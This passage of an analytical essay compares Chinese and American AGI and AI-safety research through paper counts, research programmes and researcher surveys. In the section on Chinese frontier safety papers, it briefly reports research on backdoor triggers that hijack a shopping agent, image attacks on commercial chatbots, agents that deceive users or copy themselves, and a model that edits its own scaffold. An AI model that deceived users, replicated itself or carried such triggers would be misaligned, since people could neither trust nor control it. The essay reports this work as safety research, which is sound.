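A total for all Chinese AI research has to come from elsewhere. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at CSET, keeps a large database of research articles. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that about 45,000 articles on AI safety appeared between 2018 and 2023, making up about 2% of AI research. That implies about 2.25 million AI articles worldwide. Authors at Chinese organisations contributed to 12% of the safety articles and, according to ETO, tend to have a smaller share of safety research than of AI research as a whole. They must therefore have contributed to more than 12% of all AI articles, or at least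 270,000. CSET's study covers one year less, so 200,000 is a cautious figure.

| Compared with | Narrow count (61 papers) | Broad count (850 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| CSET's own collection: 850 papers | 7% | 100% |
| The collection plus 3,000 excluded papers (an assumed number) | 1.6% | 22% |
| All Chinese AI articles: at least 200,000 | 0.03% | 0.4% |

The same study can therefore support shares from 0.03% to 22%, excluding the first row, which is 100% by definition. None of these is a good estimate of how much Chinese research is about AGI. CSET stopped looking for relevant papers once it had enough to make its case, so both counts are too low by an unknown amount. It says the collection "does not—and is not meant to—represent Chinese AI research in general".

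The study shows that Chinese researchers were working on every topic CSET associated with AGI, which refutes the claim that they work only on applications. It can't show that AGI is a national priority, or even that the researchers who wrote the 850 papers would describe AGI as their goal. An earlier CSET study, published in 2020, was based on 352 Chinese papers over ten topics. The increase from 352 to 850 is not a sign of growth, because a computer selected the earlier set and experts selected the later one.

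### What an American collection would show

CSET said it would be useful to compare China's efforts with those elsewhere, but it did not collect American papers in the same way. Without that comparison, a reader can't tell whether 850 is a lot.

The broad rule would probably also count thousands of American papers written without much thought of AGI. Its twelve topics include generative models, reinforcement learning, computer vision, and learning from a handful of examples, and American researchers led in several of these fields during the same period. If 850 papers are enough to prove that China is pursuing AGI, the same rule would prove that America is too, and perhaps Britain and Canada.

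The narrow rule would have the opposite problem. OpenAI's declared purpose is to build AGI, and its "Deep Double Descent" was one of the most highly cited AI papers of 2019. The paper studies a technical puzzle about training, in which larger models and more data can make performance worse. It would not belong with papers that discuss AGI in the abstract, and it doesn't fit neatly into any of the twelve topics either. Researchers at a company trying to build AGI spend most of their time on problems like this one.

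A fairer test would use random samples of AI papers from China and the United States, in both Chinese and English and from the same years. Reviewers would not see the authors' names or institutions, and would record separately whether each paper mentions general intelligence as an aim and whether it studies an ability relevant to that aim. This would give the share of each country's papers in each category. The results would be weak evidence of intentions, but they would show whether Chinese researchers differ from American ones in what they study.

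### Topics in the most influential research

A different CSET study, *Comparing U.S. and Chinese Contributions to High-Impact AI Research*, applies the same method to both countries. It covers 2010 to 2019 and uses two groups of papers, the 5% of AI publications with the most citations and everything from 13 leading AI conferences. It includes preprints, the drafts researchers post online before or instead of formal publication, because companies like OpenAI often release their work that way.

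In 2010 Chinese researchers published half as many of the highly cited papers as American researchers did, but by 2019 they had caught up. The Chinese share of the conference papers rose from 13% to 31%, while the American share fell from 55% to 51%. In 2019, 24% of each country's highly cited papers were collaborations with the other, and these count toward both countries' totals.

CSET then grouped papers on related subjects and looked for groups in which each country had more than its usual share. China's were in general-purpose computer vision and in applications of AI to surveillance and industry. Those of the United States were in AI ethics and safety and in new methods for deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI. The deep learning methods included deep reinforcement learning and transformers, the design that language models such as ChatGPT use.

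This is the best bibliometric support for the view that Chinese research leans towards applications, and it fits the many face-recognition papers that CSET discarded in its other study. But the pattern is less clear-cut than it sounds. General-purpose computer vision is basic research that could be used in robots as well as police cameras. A country can also publish a lot on a subject in which it is relatively weak, and by then China matched the United States in highly cited AI papers overall. And an American paper that improved the transformer is no more proof of an interest in AGI than a Chinese paper on the same subject.

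The age of the data is a bigger limitation. The comparison ends in 2019, and Hannas and colleagues describe a burst of large models from Chinese companies two years later. In June 2021, Alibaba's research academy announced a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and said it aimed to make it the world's leading AGI model. The next month, Baidu and the state-backed Pengcheng Laboratory launched a language model with 260 billion parameters. The comparison covers Chinese research before the country's companies began building systems like these, so it isn't a reliable description of that research in 2026.

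ETO's *The state of global AI research* reports that the five institutions with the most AI articles between 2017 and 2022 were all Chinese. The Chinese Academy of Sciences alone had nearly 20,000 in English. Poleg's *U.S. vs. China Share of AI Research Papers*, which uses the open research catalogue OpenAlex, reports that by 2025 Chinese institutions appeared on about twice as many indexed AI papers as American ones. China could therefore devote a smaller share of its AI research to AGI than the United States does and still publish more papers on the subject.

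### Safety articles by country

Counts of safety research are newer and cover both countries. ETO trained a machine-learning model to recognise articles about AI safety and applied it to its whole database. Its definition of AI safety is very broad, including security and "related concerns", and it warns that the model sometimes includes irrelevant articles. ETO's *AI safety* gives the latest figures, which cover English-language articles from 2019 to 2024. An article counts for a country if at least one author works at an organisation there.

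| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Safety articles, 2019–2024 | 11,829 | 6,772 |
| Share of the world total | 21% | 12% |
| Growth, 2019–2024 | 66% | 365% |
| Average citations per article | 48.1 | 35.5 |
| Articles among the most-cited tenth | 1,643 | 916 |

China has produced the second-most safety articles of any country, more than twice as many as Germany, which is third. Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences rank second and third among organisations, behind Carnegie Mellon University. Tsinghua ranks first if one counts only the most-cited articles.

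The growth rates suggest that the six-year totals understate China's current position. If each country's output had grown at a steady rate, American organisations would have contributed to about 2,500 safety articles in 2024 and Chinese ones to about 2,100. These are rough estimates calculated from the totals and growth rates, and real growth was probably uneven. Fast growth doesn't guarantee influence. India's output rose by 1,481%, but its articles average only 13 citations.

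Comparing ETO's successive editions is less useful, because ETO has probably changed its data or its classifier, or has more articles with no information about where the authors work. American organisations had authors on 30% of safety articles in the data for 2018 to 2023, but 21% in the data for 2019 to 2024. China stayed at 12%. Thirty per cent of the earlier 45,000 articles is about 13,500, while the newer data has only 11,829 American articles. American output was growing, so replacing 2018 with 2024 should have raised the total.

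The same caution applies to the most-cited tenth of articles. The American share fell from 58% in ETO's first analysis, *The state of global AI safety research*, to 44% and now 30%. China's share also fell, from 20% to 18% and then 16%, so the American figures alone are not evidence that the United States was losing its lead to China.

### Does China neglect safety?

China's 12% share of safety articles is small compared with its share of all AI research. If Chinese institutions publish twice as many AI papers as American ones, as Poleg's figure suggests, but slightly fewer on safety, then a Chinese AI paper is a bit less than half as likely as an American one to be about safety. This estimate is approximate because the two databases don't cover exactly the same papers, but ETO found a gap in the same direction within its own data. ETO also stressed that safety is a small part of AI research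 in both countries.

ETO measures safety papers as a share of all AI research, so China's lower share doesn't show that Chinese AGI researchers care less about safety. Suppose two countries each publish 1,000 papers on advanced general-purpose models, including 100 about safety, and one of them also publishes 9,000 papers on factory inspection, none of which raises any question about losing control of AI. Safety would make up 1% of that country's AI research and 10% of the other's, although the people building general-purpose models behave identically in both. China's strength in industrial applications would produce some of the observed gap in the same way. Comparing safety papers with papers on frontier models would avoid this problem.

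ETO's definition of safety research is also too broad for its article counts to show how much attention each country gives to severe risks from advanced AI. Among companies, the leading producers of safety articles include Google, Microsoft and IBM, followed by Amazon, Tencent and Alibaba. Robert Bosch, a German engineering company that makes car parts and power tools, is eighth with 93 articles, while OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek are not in the top ten. Bosch might study whether a self-driving car will fail to notice a pedestrian, which is safety research but has little to do with whether a highly capable AI system will deceive its developers.

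### Chinese papers on frontier safety

Concordia AI, an organisation that studies and promotes AI safety in China, made a much narrower count for *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). It collected papers from April 2023 to May 2024 that dealt with large models or AI models for scientific research and to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially. It left out work on smaller models, even when it was relevant to safety. It also left out work on protecting AI systems from theft and intrusion, but kept research on attacks that make a model misbehave.

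Concordia AI found an average of six such papers a month in the first seven months and nearly 15 a month in the next six, or roughly 130 in total. ETO's broader count averages more than 1,100 Chinese safety articles a year, about nine times the annual rate in Concordia AI's narrower count. As with CSET's AGI papers, the definition affects the count far more than any plausible counting error.

The rise from six to 15 is still informative because Concordia AI used the same rule throughout. But interest in large models surged over the same period, so some of the rise may only reflect safety researchers switching from work on small models, which didn't qualify, to work on large ones, which did. To that extent, their work would have become more relevant to frontier risks without increasing in quantity.

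Concordia AI also identified the groups behind the papers. It looked at the last two or three authors on each paper, who in this field are usually the senior researchers guiding the work, and listed every group with at least one person in that position on three or more papers. Eleven groups qualified, most of them at universities in Beijing and Shanghai. They include teams at Peking, Tsinghua, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, and the American-owned Microsoft Research Asia. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, also qualified, but through researchers based in the United States. An earlier list from October 2023 had 13 groups. Concordia AI attributes the drop to its stricter standard and says that more Chinese groups were taking an interest in safety.

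The largest subject was alignment, or getting a model to act as people intend. This included "unlearning", or making a trained model forget particular material. Researchers at Peking University and WeChat, Tencent's messaging service, showed that hidden triggers they planted in an AI agent could take it over while it shopped online. Some Chinese safety research is about American products. For example, a team from Tsinghua and the company RealAI used altered images to attack Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V.

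Other groups wrote tests. The Shanghai AI Laboratory published a set that includes more than 200 questions on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical harm. A test from Tianjin University looked for signs of "power-seeking" and "self-awareness". Both are frontier safety work by any definition. Another test from the Shanghai laboratory checks whether a model is harmless and whether it respects Chinese values such as harmony, so even this narrow count includes some work close to content safety. By the end of 2024, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter had reported a database of over 40 Chinese safety evaluations, with at least three government-backed institutes publishing tests for frontier risks.

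Concordia AI found few papers on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. However, its count excluded work on small models, which much of this research uses because they are easier to analyze. The low count therefore does not show that Chinese researchers had no interest in the subject.

The subjects have since changed with the technology. Later issues of the newsletter mention Chinese papers on measuring the risk that AI agents will copy themselves (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*) and on agents that deceive their users (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25*, from February 2026). A later 2026 issue, Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, adds agent security and interpretability. Researchers at American AGI companies worry about the same problems. Because these examples were picked for a newsletter, they show which problems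 Chinese researchers were working on but not how many people were working on them.

ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, published in October 2026, describes Chinese technical safety research as still growing and argues that its main obstacle is a lack of money rather than of concern. If that is right, a count of safety papers partly measures how many people can find paid work in the field. A Chinese student who worries about losing control of AI but takes a job at an e-commerce company will not appear in any of these figures.

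### Research that no database contains

Company secrecy affects counts of AGI research more than counts of academic subjects. None of the 12 most prolific institutions in CSET's collection is a company, yet Hannas and colleagues reported that Alibaba was publicly promising the world's leading AGI model by 2021. Counts can miss companies' safety work for the same reason. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, found published safety results for only 3.6% of 857 Chinese model releases (The Indian Express, *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*), but the companies may have run private tests.

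Each count misses some work written in Chinese. For its AGI study, CSET searched Chinese journals but could not get the full text of Chinese theses, which seemed from their titles more likely to be relevant than journal articles. ETO leaves out articles published only in Chinese. Adding them would raise the number of Chinese articles on safety, but also the number on topics such as crop monitoring and traffic control, so the share devoted to safety could go up or down.

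Even public papers can be hard to count, because relevant work may not use the term "AGI". Baidu and Pengcheng Laboratory presented their 2021 model as an advance in language processing, with record scores on 60 language tasks. Four years earlier, a national laboratory led by Baidu had announced that it would build a research platform for general AI. Someone searching for "AGI" in descriptions of the model's results might miss it, although many researchers now consider large language models the most promising route to AGI. CSET's collection covers the years in which these models became prominent, but the team says that they were "not a specific focus" of its study, which concentrated on brain science and human thought. So the broad count of 850 seems too generous in some ways but leaves out much of the research that turned out to matter most.

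These omissions probably also distort the comparison between China and the United States. In CSET's collection, most Chinese work related to AGI comes from universities and state-backed institutes, where scientists need publications to advance their careers. The best-known American efforts are at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which can succeed without publishing. If that contrast holds across the field, counting papers will overstate China's interest in AGI relative to that of the United States.

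## What Chinese and American research programmes work on

Two laboratories may publish similar papers on how a robot should grip a cup, one because it wants to sell warehouse robots and the other because it thinks a machine must handle objects before it can think like a person. Research programmes help to distinguish these aims, because programme leaders have to explain what individual projects are for.

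Qian collected such explanations from Chinese companies, universities and state-backed institutes. Qian found that many of them describe a similar route to AGI, in which a machine learns by acting in the physical world. Leading American laboratories mostly describe a different route, in which AI systems that write software take over AI research.

### Learning from the world or from code

The fullest description Qian found comes from Zhang Peng, chief executive of Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). In his account, developers first build a "brain" that handles language and images and has some grasp of the physical world, then give it hands and feet. The system predicts the effects of its actions, acts, and uses the result to update its own model.

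A robot clearing a table needs multimodal perception, such as sight, sound and touch. It also needs a world model, which predicts how its surroundings will respond to an action, for example that a glass will fall if pushed over the edge. A reasoning language model plans by working through steps in words, whereas a world model simulates the physical situations that would follow an action. If a wet glass slips from the robot's grip, the difference between the prediction and the result becomes training data, and the robot grips the next wet glass more firmly.

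Wu Yongming, who runs Alibaba, justifies this effort by arguing that existing text and images contain only what people have already expressed, while a machine that acts can collect data nobody has written down. Nobody has built Wu's complete loop yet, but companies are working on the parts. Alibaba and the payments company Ant Group have released models meant to control robots, and Ant calls its own a step towards AGI. Local governments pay for "boot camps" in which hundreds of robots, some remotely controlled by people, practise everyday tasks.

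The American route is recursive self-improvement, which doesn't require a physical body. Developers train an AI agent to write code well, then gradually give it more of the work of building the next model, such as running experiments and finding errors. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, described such a cycle and said AI might do most or all of a software engineer's work within six to twelve months. Sam Altman of OpenAI has set 2028 as a target for a fully automated system that builds its successor. Qian reports that some people doubt whether AI can soon handle the messier parts of the job, such as managing projects, but that researchers at the leading laboratories broadly expect agents to do much more of the research.

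The two loops would run at very different speeds. A company with enough chips can run thousands of software experiments at once, but a robot has to wait for physical events, such as a glass falling. Robots can practise faster in a simulated kitchen, but the skills must then carry over to a real one. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) say in the CSET study *China's Embodied AI* that it is hard to find out how well Chinese groups have achieved this.

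Qian's Chinese route is also a composite, since few of the people who contribute to it endorse every step.

| Company or scientist | Emphasis, according to Qian |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Multimodal models, with no clear interest in robots |
| Z.ai | Coding agents, with a newer interest in physical AI |
| MiniMax, another young AI company | Multimodal models |
| ByteDance and Tencent | World models |
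| Zhang Bo and Zhou Bowen | Embodied AI as the last stage before AGI |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | A biological stage after embodied AI |
| Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner | Large models as the foundation for everything else, including robots |

Z.ai is hard to classify because its chief executive gave the best account of the embodied loop, yet the company treats coding agents as central, so it is also pursuing the American route.

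### Chinese doubts about language models

The embodied route appeals partly because many senior Chinese scientists don't think language models alone can reach AGI. Hannas and colleagues collected their objections in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*. Tang Jie, who founded Zhipu and designed several language models, expects larger models to keep improving but thinks human-level AI has to be "embodied in the world". Ya-Qin Zhang complains that language models waste computing power and don't truly understand physical reality. Zheng Qinghua, the president of Tongji University, says the models need too much data, lose old skills when they learn new ones, reason poorly and don't detect their own errors.

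Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences wants to copy the structure of the brain. His team builds "spiking" networks, in which artificial neurons send timed pulses, as biological neurons do.

Some of these complaints are out of date. Song-Chun Zhu, the director of BIGAI, said that large models lacked mathematical reasoning, but MiniMax reports in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) that its language model M2.7 scored 94.2% on the 2026 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. This result doesn't refute Tang's argument for a body, because a mathematics exam doesn't test whether a model understands what happens to a dropped glass.

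Hannas and colleagues also checked whether scientists' research matched their statements. They searched for Chinese papers that mentioned both general AI and language models, found 78, discarded 15 as off topic, and picked out 24 that address weaknesses of language models. Zhu, Zeng and Tang co-wrote some of these, so they do at least some of the work they call for. But a laboratory that wanted only better language models would also publish some of the 24, such as a survey of how models learn from examples in a prompt and a study of more efficient ways to adapt large models.

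Researchers outside China have these doubts too. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, complained that language models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room". Hannas and colleagues say that Chinese critics make much the same points as foreign ones. They think the difference is that the Chinese state pays for alternatives, while American companies put most of their money into language models.

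### Institutes that keep language models in the plan

Several of the best-known Chinese programmes treat language models as an early stage. Zhang Bo, who pioneered embodied AI in China in the 1980s and directs Tsinghua University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, describes three stages of interaction: language models with people, then AI agents with a virtual world, and then embodied AI with the physical world. A coding agent belongs to the second stage because it acts inside a computer and gets the result back. By Zhang's account, then, American laboratories are following the same sequence as Chinese ones, even if they plan to stop at an earlier stage.

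Zhou Bowen, who directs the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, also puts embodied interaction at the end of the path to AGI. In 2024 he described that path as a "fusion of generalist and expert", which would combine the breadth of a general model with the skill of a specialised one, neither of which requires a robot.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), another state-backed institute, works on several routes to AGI. Its founder, Huang Tiejun, names three: models trained on huge amounts of data, embodied models that learn by trial and error, and emulation of the brain. He thinks AGI will depend on combining them. The academy has since predicted that world models will become the main route in 2026, as the field moves from predicting the next word to predicting the next state of the world.

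BAAI researcher Wang Yequan and a colleague in Singapore wrote that embodied AI is either an essential path to AGI or part of its definition. If AGI must have a body by definition, a program that did every office job would not qualify, and some of the disagreement between Chinese and American researchers would be about what "AGI" means.

Embodied AI also has a large commercial side, which makes the field hard to classify. According to *China's Embodied AI*, China's national standards library issued a grading scheme for it in October 2024, with AGI as the highest grade. A 2025 white paper from the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence lists 15 research areas. Some, such as navigation, would be useful to any robot company, but "embodied consciousness and emotion" would be an odd thing to study if the goal were only warehouse robots. Beijing's plan for 2025 to 2027 has more practical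 targets: about 10,000 robots in use and an industrial cluster worth 100 billion yuan. Hannas and colleagues acknowledge that some of this research may lead only to better robots.

### Zhu's machine with values

BIGAI has broken with language models more sharply. Zhu founded it in 2020 on the premise that models trained on ever more data are a dead end, and he likens China's achievements in this area to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is the moon. BIGAI promises "small data, big tasks", a system that learns to do many things from few examples, whereas a language model learns from trillions of words to do one simple task, predicting the next word.

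Zhu requires general AI to have values, which would give it a basis for choosing its own tasks. For example, a household robot that valued the family's comfort might notice an empty water jug and fill it without being told. Zhu also presents values as a safety measure, arguing that people trust each other when they recognise shared values. BIGAI's test for general AI therefore covers five kinds of value, from "elementary self-value" to "group value", as well as vision, language, movement and learning.

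Hannas and colleagues also see a political purpose, which is to keep general AI within the Party's ideology. In the passages they quote, Zhu mentions human values, the economy and people's livelihoods, but not Party doctrine. Still, a state-backed institute is unlikely to choose values that openly conflict with the Party's.

The source of the values is less clear. CSET's researchers describe them as defined in advance, while Qian says BIGAI wants the machine to form its own from human examples. A fixed list may leave out something important, and a machine that learns from people may learn the wrong lesson. Either failure would be serious in a system that decides for itself what to do. So Zhu's work on values is alignment research, although Concordia AI's narrow count of safety papers could easily have missed it because the count covered large models.

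### Wuhan as a training ground

*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes an attempt to place AI throughout a working city. The attempt has two parts, both in the same high-tech zone. In May 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, the technology company Huawei and the zone's authorities announced a platform for general AI, which they meant to use initially in local industry and science. Its main model, Zidong Taichu, handles several kinds of input and is claimed to have 100 billion parameters. By September 2024 the computing centre that hosts it was reportedly serving 300 companies.

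The second part began in November 2022, when Peking University set up an institute in the zone with Zhu as chief scientist. Its project is a "large-scale social simulator". Chen Shuo, a laboratory head at BIGAI, says it models a three-dimensional virtual society of millions of people so that officials can examine the long-term effects of a decision. Zhu listed early warnings and monitoring population flow among its uses, so it could also be used for surveillance.

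Hannas and colleagues believe that the city is also supposed to teach the AI. As the system helps to run factories and public services, it would learn from them and develop into AGI. This would be a large version of the embodied loop, with a city in place of a robot's body. The research centre behind Zidong Taichu says it wants AI that can evolve in "open and complex environments". But the descriptions of the simulator that Hannas and colleagues quote from Zhu and Chen are mostly about forecasting and administration. They don't explain how events in Wuhan would retrain the simulator, and without that step it is only a planning tool.

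The evidence that Wuhan is a trial for the whole country is also weak. One local institute has a slogan about serving all of China, and the authors expect Beijing to extend the project if it succeeds. They say a 2025 funding guide from the National Natural Science Foundation confirms state support, but the passage they quote calls for realistic simulations in general and doesn't mention Wuhan.

### Chinese work on automating AI research

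Some Chinese groups are working on the American route. Qian's main research example is the Shanghai Innovation Institute, whose self-training system also discovered over 100 new neural network architectures, the layouts that determine how a network processes information. That matches the 105 architectures that *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports from a system called ASI-Arch. Several of the researchers on that paper work at the institute.

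ASI-Arch divides the work of a human research team among AI components. One proposes a design and writes the code, another trains a small model and scores it, and a third analyses the result and stores the lessons for the next attempt. Over 1,773 experiments, the system searched for better versions of "linear attention", a way for a language model to relate the words in a text with less computation. Averaged over 14 tests, the best design scored 0.97 percentage points higher than the starting design, while Mamba2, a leading human design, scored 0.34 points higher.

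This automates one part of AI research, but the improvement is small and the largest models in the study had only 1.3 billion parameters. People also chose the problem and the scoring method, and supplied a library of knowledge from about 100 papers. When Xu and colleagues had a language model trace the origin of each design idea, it attributed about half to that library.

*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from an overlapping group, covers more of the process. It applies the same kind of loop to architectures, training data selection and training algorithms, and reports gains in all three.

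MiniMax, the main company example, claimed in February 2026 that AI was generating 80% of its newly committed code. A company can leave routine programming to a model while people choose every experiment, so this doesn't mean that AI was doing 80% of its research. The company's next model, M2.7, is more relevant. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes how it investigates failed training runs and edits its own scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and memory. MiniMax said M2.7 took on 30% to 50% of the workload in certain research and development scenarios, according to CnTechPost's *MiniMax releases next-gen AI model M2.7 with self-evolution capabilities* (2026). The company chose the scenarios and measured the workload itself, so the figure is weak evidence about its research as a whole.

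According to Qian, neither the institute nor MiniMax mentioned recursive self-improvement. This fairly describes the announcements Qian cites, but the same groups are much more open elsewhere. Xu and colleagues write of a "closed loop for AI self-improvement", and MiniMax calls M2.7 its first model "deeply participating in its own evolution". The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself* reports that the company expects such self-evolution to move gradually towards full autonomy. The difference may be partly due to audience, since researchers writing in English for other AI researchers have less need to please Chinese officials.

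American research does not fit the contrast neatly either. Google DeepMind and the start-up World Labs build world models, and Tesla and Boston Dynamics build humanoid robots. The main difference is that Chinese groups more often present such work as the path to AGI.

### Do resources decide the theory?

Qian suggests that each country expects AGI to come from what it already has. American companies have plenty of chips, so they favour a loop that runs on computers. Chinese companies have fewer chips but a huge manufacturing industry, so they favour a loop that needs robots and factories. That loop will take long enough for China's chip supply to improve. An earlier ChinaTalk article similarly credited the United States with a commercial edge in cloud computing and software, and China with one in manufacturing that might help it in embodied AI.

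ASI-Arch offers some support for this idea, since the number of successful designs rose almost in proportion to the number of experiments. If automated research generally scales this way, a laboratory with ten times as many chips will make about ten times as many discoveries, and one with few chips has good reason to look for another approach.

But the embodied route is older than the chip shortage. Zhang Bo was studying embodied AI in the 1980s, Zhu founded BIGAI in 2020, and the Wuhan platform dates from 2021. The United States did not impose its broad restrictions on advanced chips for China until October 2022. These scientists may have gained a larger audience because of the shortage, since Beijing's city government endorsed embodied AI in May 2023 and the premier included it in the national work report in 2025. ChatGPT's success in the same period could also have drawn attention to their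 work, because it led people to look for the next step.

Chinese officials may want robots mainly to make up for a shrinking workforce. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says only that leadership in embodied AI could "in theory" put China ahead in the race to AGI.

Robot developers also need chips. MERICS's *Embodied AI*, a 2026 report from a German think tank that studies China, finds that the country has the world's largest installed base of industrial robots but that its humanoid robot makers depend on chips and software from the American company Nvidia. Beijing's plan for embodied AI calls for domestic chips to run robots, and Shanghai wants computing infrastructure to train them.

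A laboratory short of chips can also stay on the American route by using less computation. MiniMax's M2 has 229.9 billion parameters but uses only 9.8 billion of them, about 4%, for each word or part of a word it processes. ASI-Arch needed about 20,000 hours of computation on graphics processors, the chips that train most AI models. A hundred of them could finish that in just over eight days. Limited resources probably affect how much automated research a Chinese laboratory can do and how its leaders talk about AGI, but they haven't stopped Z.ai and MiniMax from investing in coding agents. As Qian points out, these agents are useful to a software company whatever it believes about AGI.

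## What researchers and company heads say they believe

In two large international surveys, AI researchers educated in Asia expected machines to outperform people sooner than other researchers did. This makes it hard to argue that Chinese researchers prefer applications because they think AGI is unrealistic, though it doesn't show that the respondents were trying to build such machines.

### When researchers expect human-level machines

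*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 1,634 contacted, 352 replied. The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents from China gave this a 50% chance of happening within 28 years, and those from the United States gave it the same chance within 76 years.

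The size of the gap depends heavily on the question. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to take over particular jobs, or all jobs:

| Years until a 50% chance | Studied in Asia | Studied in North America |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 30 | 74 |
| Automation of all jobs | 104 | 169 |
| Surgeon | 31 | 41 |
| Retail salesperson | 10 | 20 |
| Truck driver | 10 | 11 |
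| AI researcher | 109 | 124 |

As a group, respondents from Asia predicted that machines would do every task better than people in 30 years, but that AI researchers would keep their jobs for 109. These predictions can't both be right, because a machine that does every task better than people must also do AI research better. The North American answers are inconsistent in the same way. Different people answered the two questions, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of decades. The 28-year figure for China is better evidence that Chinese researchers took the idea of human-level machines seriously than that they had a firm date in mind.

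The regional gap remained after Grace and colleagues adjusted for seniority, citations, gender and question wording, with North Americans expecting to wait almost three times as long as Asians. But they classified people by where they took their first degree, and many of those from Asia had since moved abroad, so a respondent counted as Chinese could have been a doctoral student in California. Only about 30% of respondents had studied anywhere in Asia, so the figure for China comes from at most a little over a hundred people.

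*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) repeated the survey in autumn 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading venues. Overall, they gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. Those whose first degree was from Asia expected it 11 years earlier than everyone else.

The gap between forecasts from Asia and those from elsewhere has probably narrowed since 2016, though the two figures aren't directly comparable. The earlier figure compares Asia with North America alone, and the later one compares Asia with all other regions combined. Forecasts also shortened from 45 years to 24, which left less room for disagreement.

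The wording of the question had a bigger effect than region in 2023. Researchers asked to name the year when the chance would reach 50% typically chose a date 17 years away. Others were asked for the chance for particular years, and their answers implied a wait of 34 years. Each version went to a random half of the sample, so wording doesn't explain the regional gap, but its effect is a good reason not to take any of the dates too literally.

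The surveys also covered risk. In 2016 the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run result would be extremely bad, such as human extinction, and 48% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. In 2023 between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. These figures combine all regions, so they don't show whether researchers from China worry more or less than Americans.

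### Whether people should build it

Chinese researchers have run their own surveys, with questions closer to what people want to build. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023), whose first author is Zeng Yi, who researches brain-inspired AI, reports 1,032 valid responses collected between May and July 2021. It defines "strong AI" as AI that can do everything people can, or that surpasses people in every aspect of intelligence.

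In Zeng and Sun's survey, about 77% of respondents thought that people should develop strong AI, and 68% thought that it would pose an existential risk to humanity. If everyone answered both questions, at least 45% held both views. In response to an open question about risks, the most common worry was that people would be unable to control the technology. The benefit respondents named most often was higher productivity, because strong AI could replace or extend human abilities. They apparently thought the benefits were worth a serious risk.

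A smaller group of 63 respondents held honours from Chinese AI and computing societies or from BAAI, the state-backed institute in Beijing. Their answers were similar: 81% thought strong AI was achievable, 79% thought people should develop it, and 72% saw an existential risk. But only 5%, or about three people, thought autonomous AI could reach human level by 2030, while 21% thought it would get no further than the level of a fruit fly.

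Zeng and Sun conclude that Chinese researchers expect strong AI somewhat later than foreign ones, which seems to contradict Grace and colleagues. They base this on two percentages that measure different things. In the Chinese survey, 89% of respondents gave any date at all, including "after 2120". In a foreign survey, Toby Walsh asked experts when the chance would reach 90%, and the result was 2109. The most popular answer in the Chinese survey was 2050, which gives little reason to think that the respondents were unusually pessimistic.

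Zeng's group ran another survey soon after the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter in March 2023. The letter called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence's *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023) reports the views of 566 people in China. About 27% supported the pause and another 6% wanted to stop all research on large models for six months, while 31% opposed it and 30% thought a pause would not work.

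Among people who worked on large models, 46% opposed the pause, but 81% supported mandatory ethics, safety and governance rules for every large model used in public-facing services. Of all the groups in these surveys, this one is the closest to frontier developers. But the percentages are consistent with a group of just 70 people, and the question about rules was so broad that a respondent could have been thinking of offensive chatbot answers. In the written comments, which were more specific, some supporters feared that AI would enslave or destroy humanity, while some opponents argued that large models would never lead to real intelligence and that the state should not favour them.

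### Why frontier laboratories may think differently

None of these surveys sampled the staff of frontier laboratories as a group. In 2016, 82% of respondents to the international survey worked in academia. Zeng and Sun published their questionnaire openly and shared it through WeChat, including with their own contacts. Only 29% of their respondents worked in AI. Zeng is well known for his interest in long-term risk, so people who share it may have been more likely to see the survey and fill it in. The survey also predates DeepSeek, which started in 2023.

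*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, adds that expert surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about their field. Experts also have no track record of successful AGI predictions to judge them by. In both China and America, people who join a laboratory to build AGI are probably even more optimistic than the average conference author.

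Future recruits may be optimistic too. In a 2024 survey published by the Jamestown Foundation, 80% of students at elite Chinese universities agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and 7.5% thought the harms could be greater. But the question was about AI in general, so a student could agree because they expected better medical scans, for example, without having any view on AGI.

### What Liang Wenfeng told investors

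Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, gave the clearest statement by a Chinese company head that AGI comes before products, and he didn't intend it for the public. In 2026 DeepSeek raised money from outside investors for the first time, and Liang spent four hours answering their questions online. An apparent record of the meeting spread on the Chinese internet in late July.

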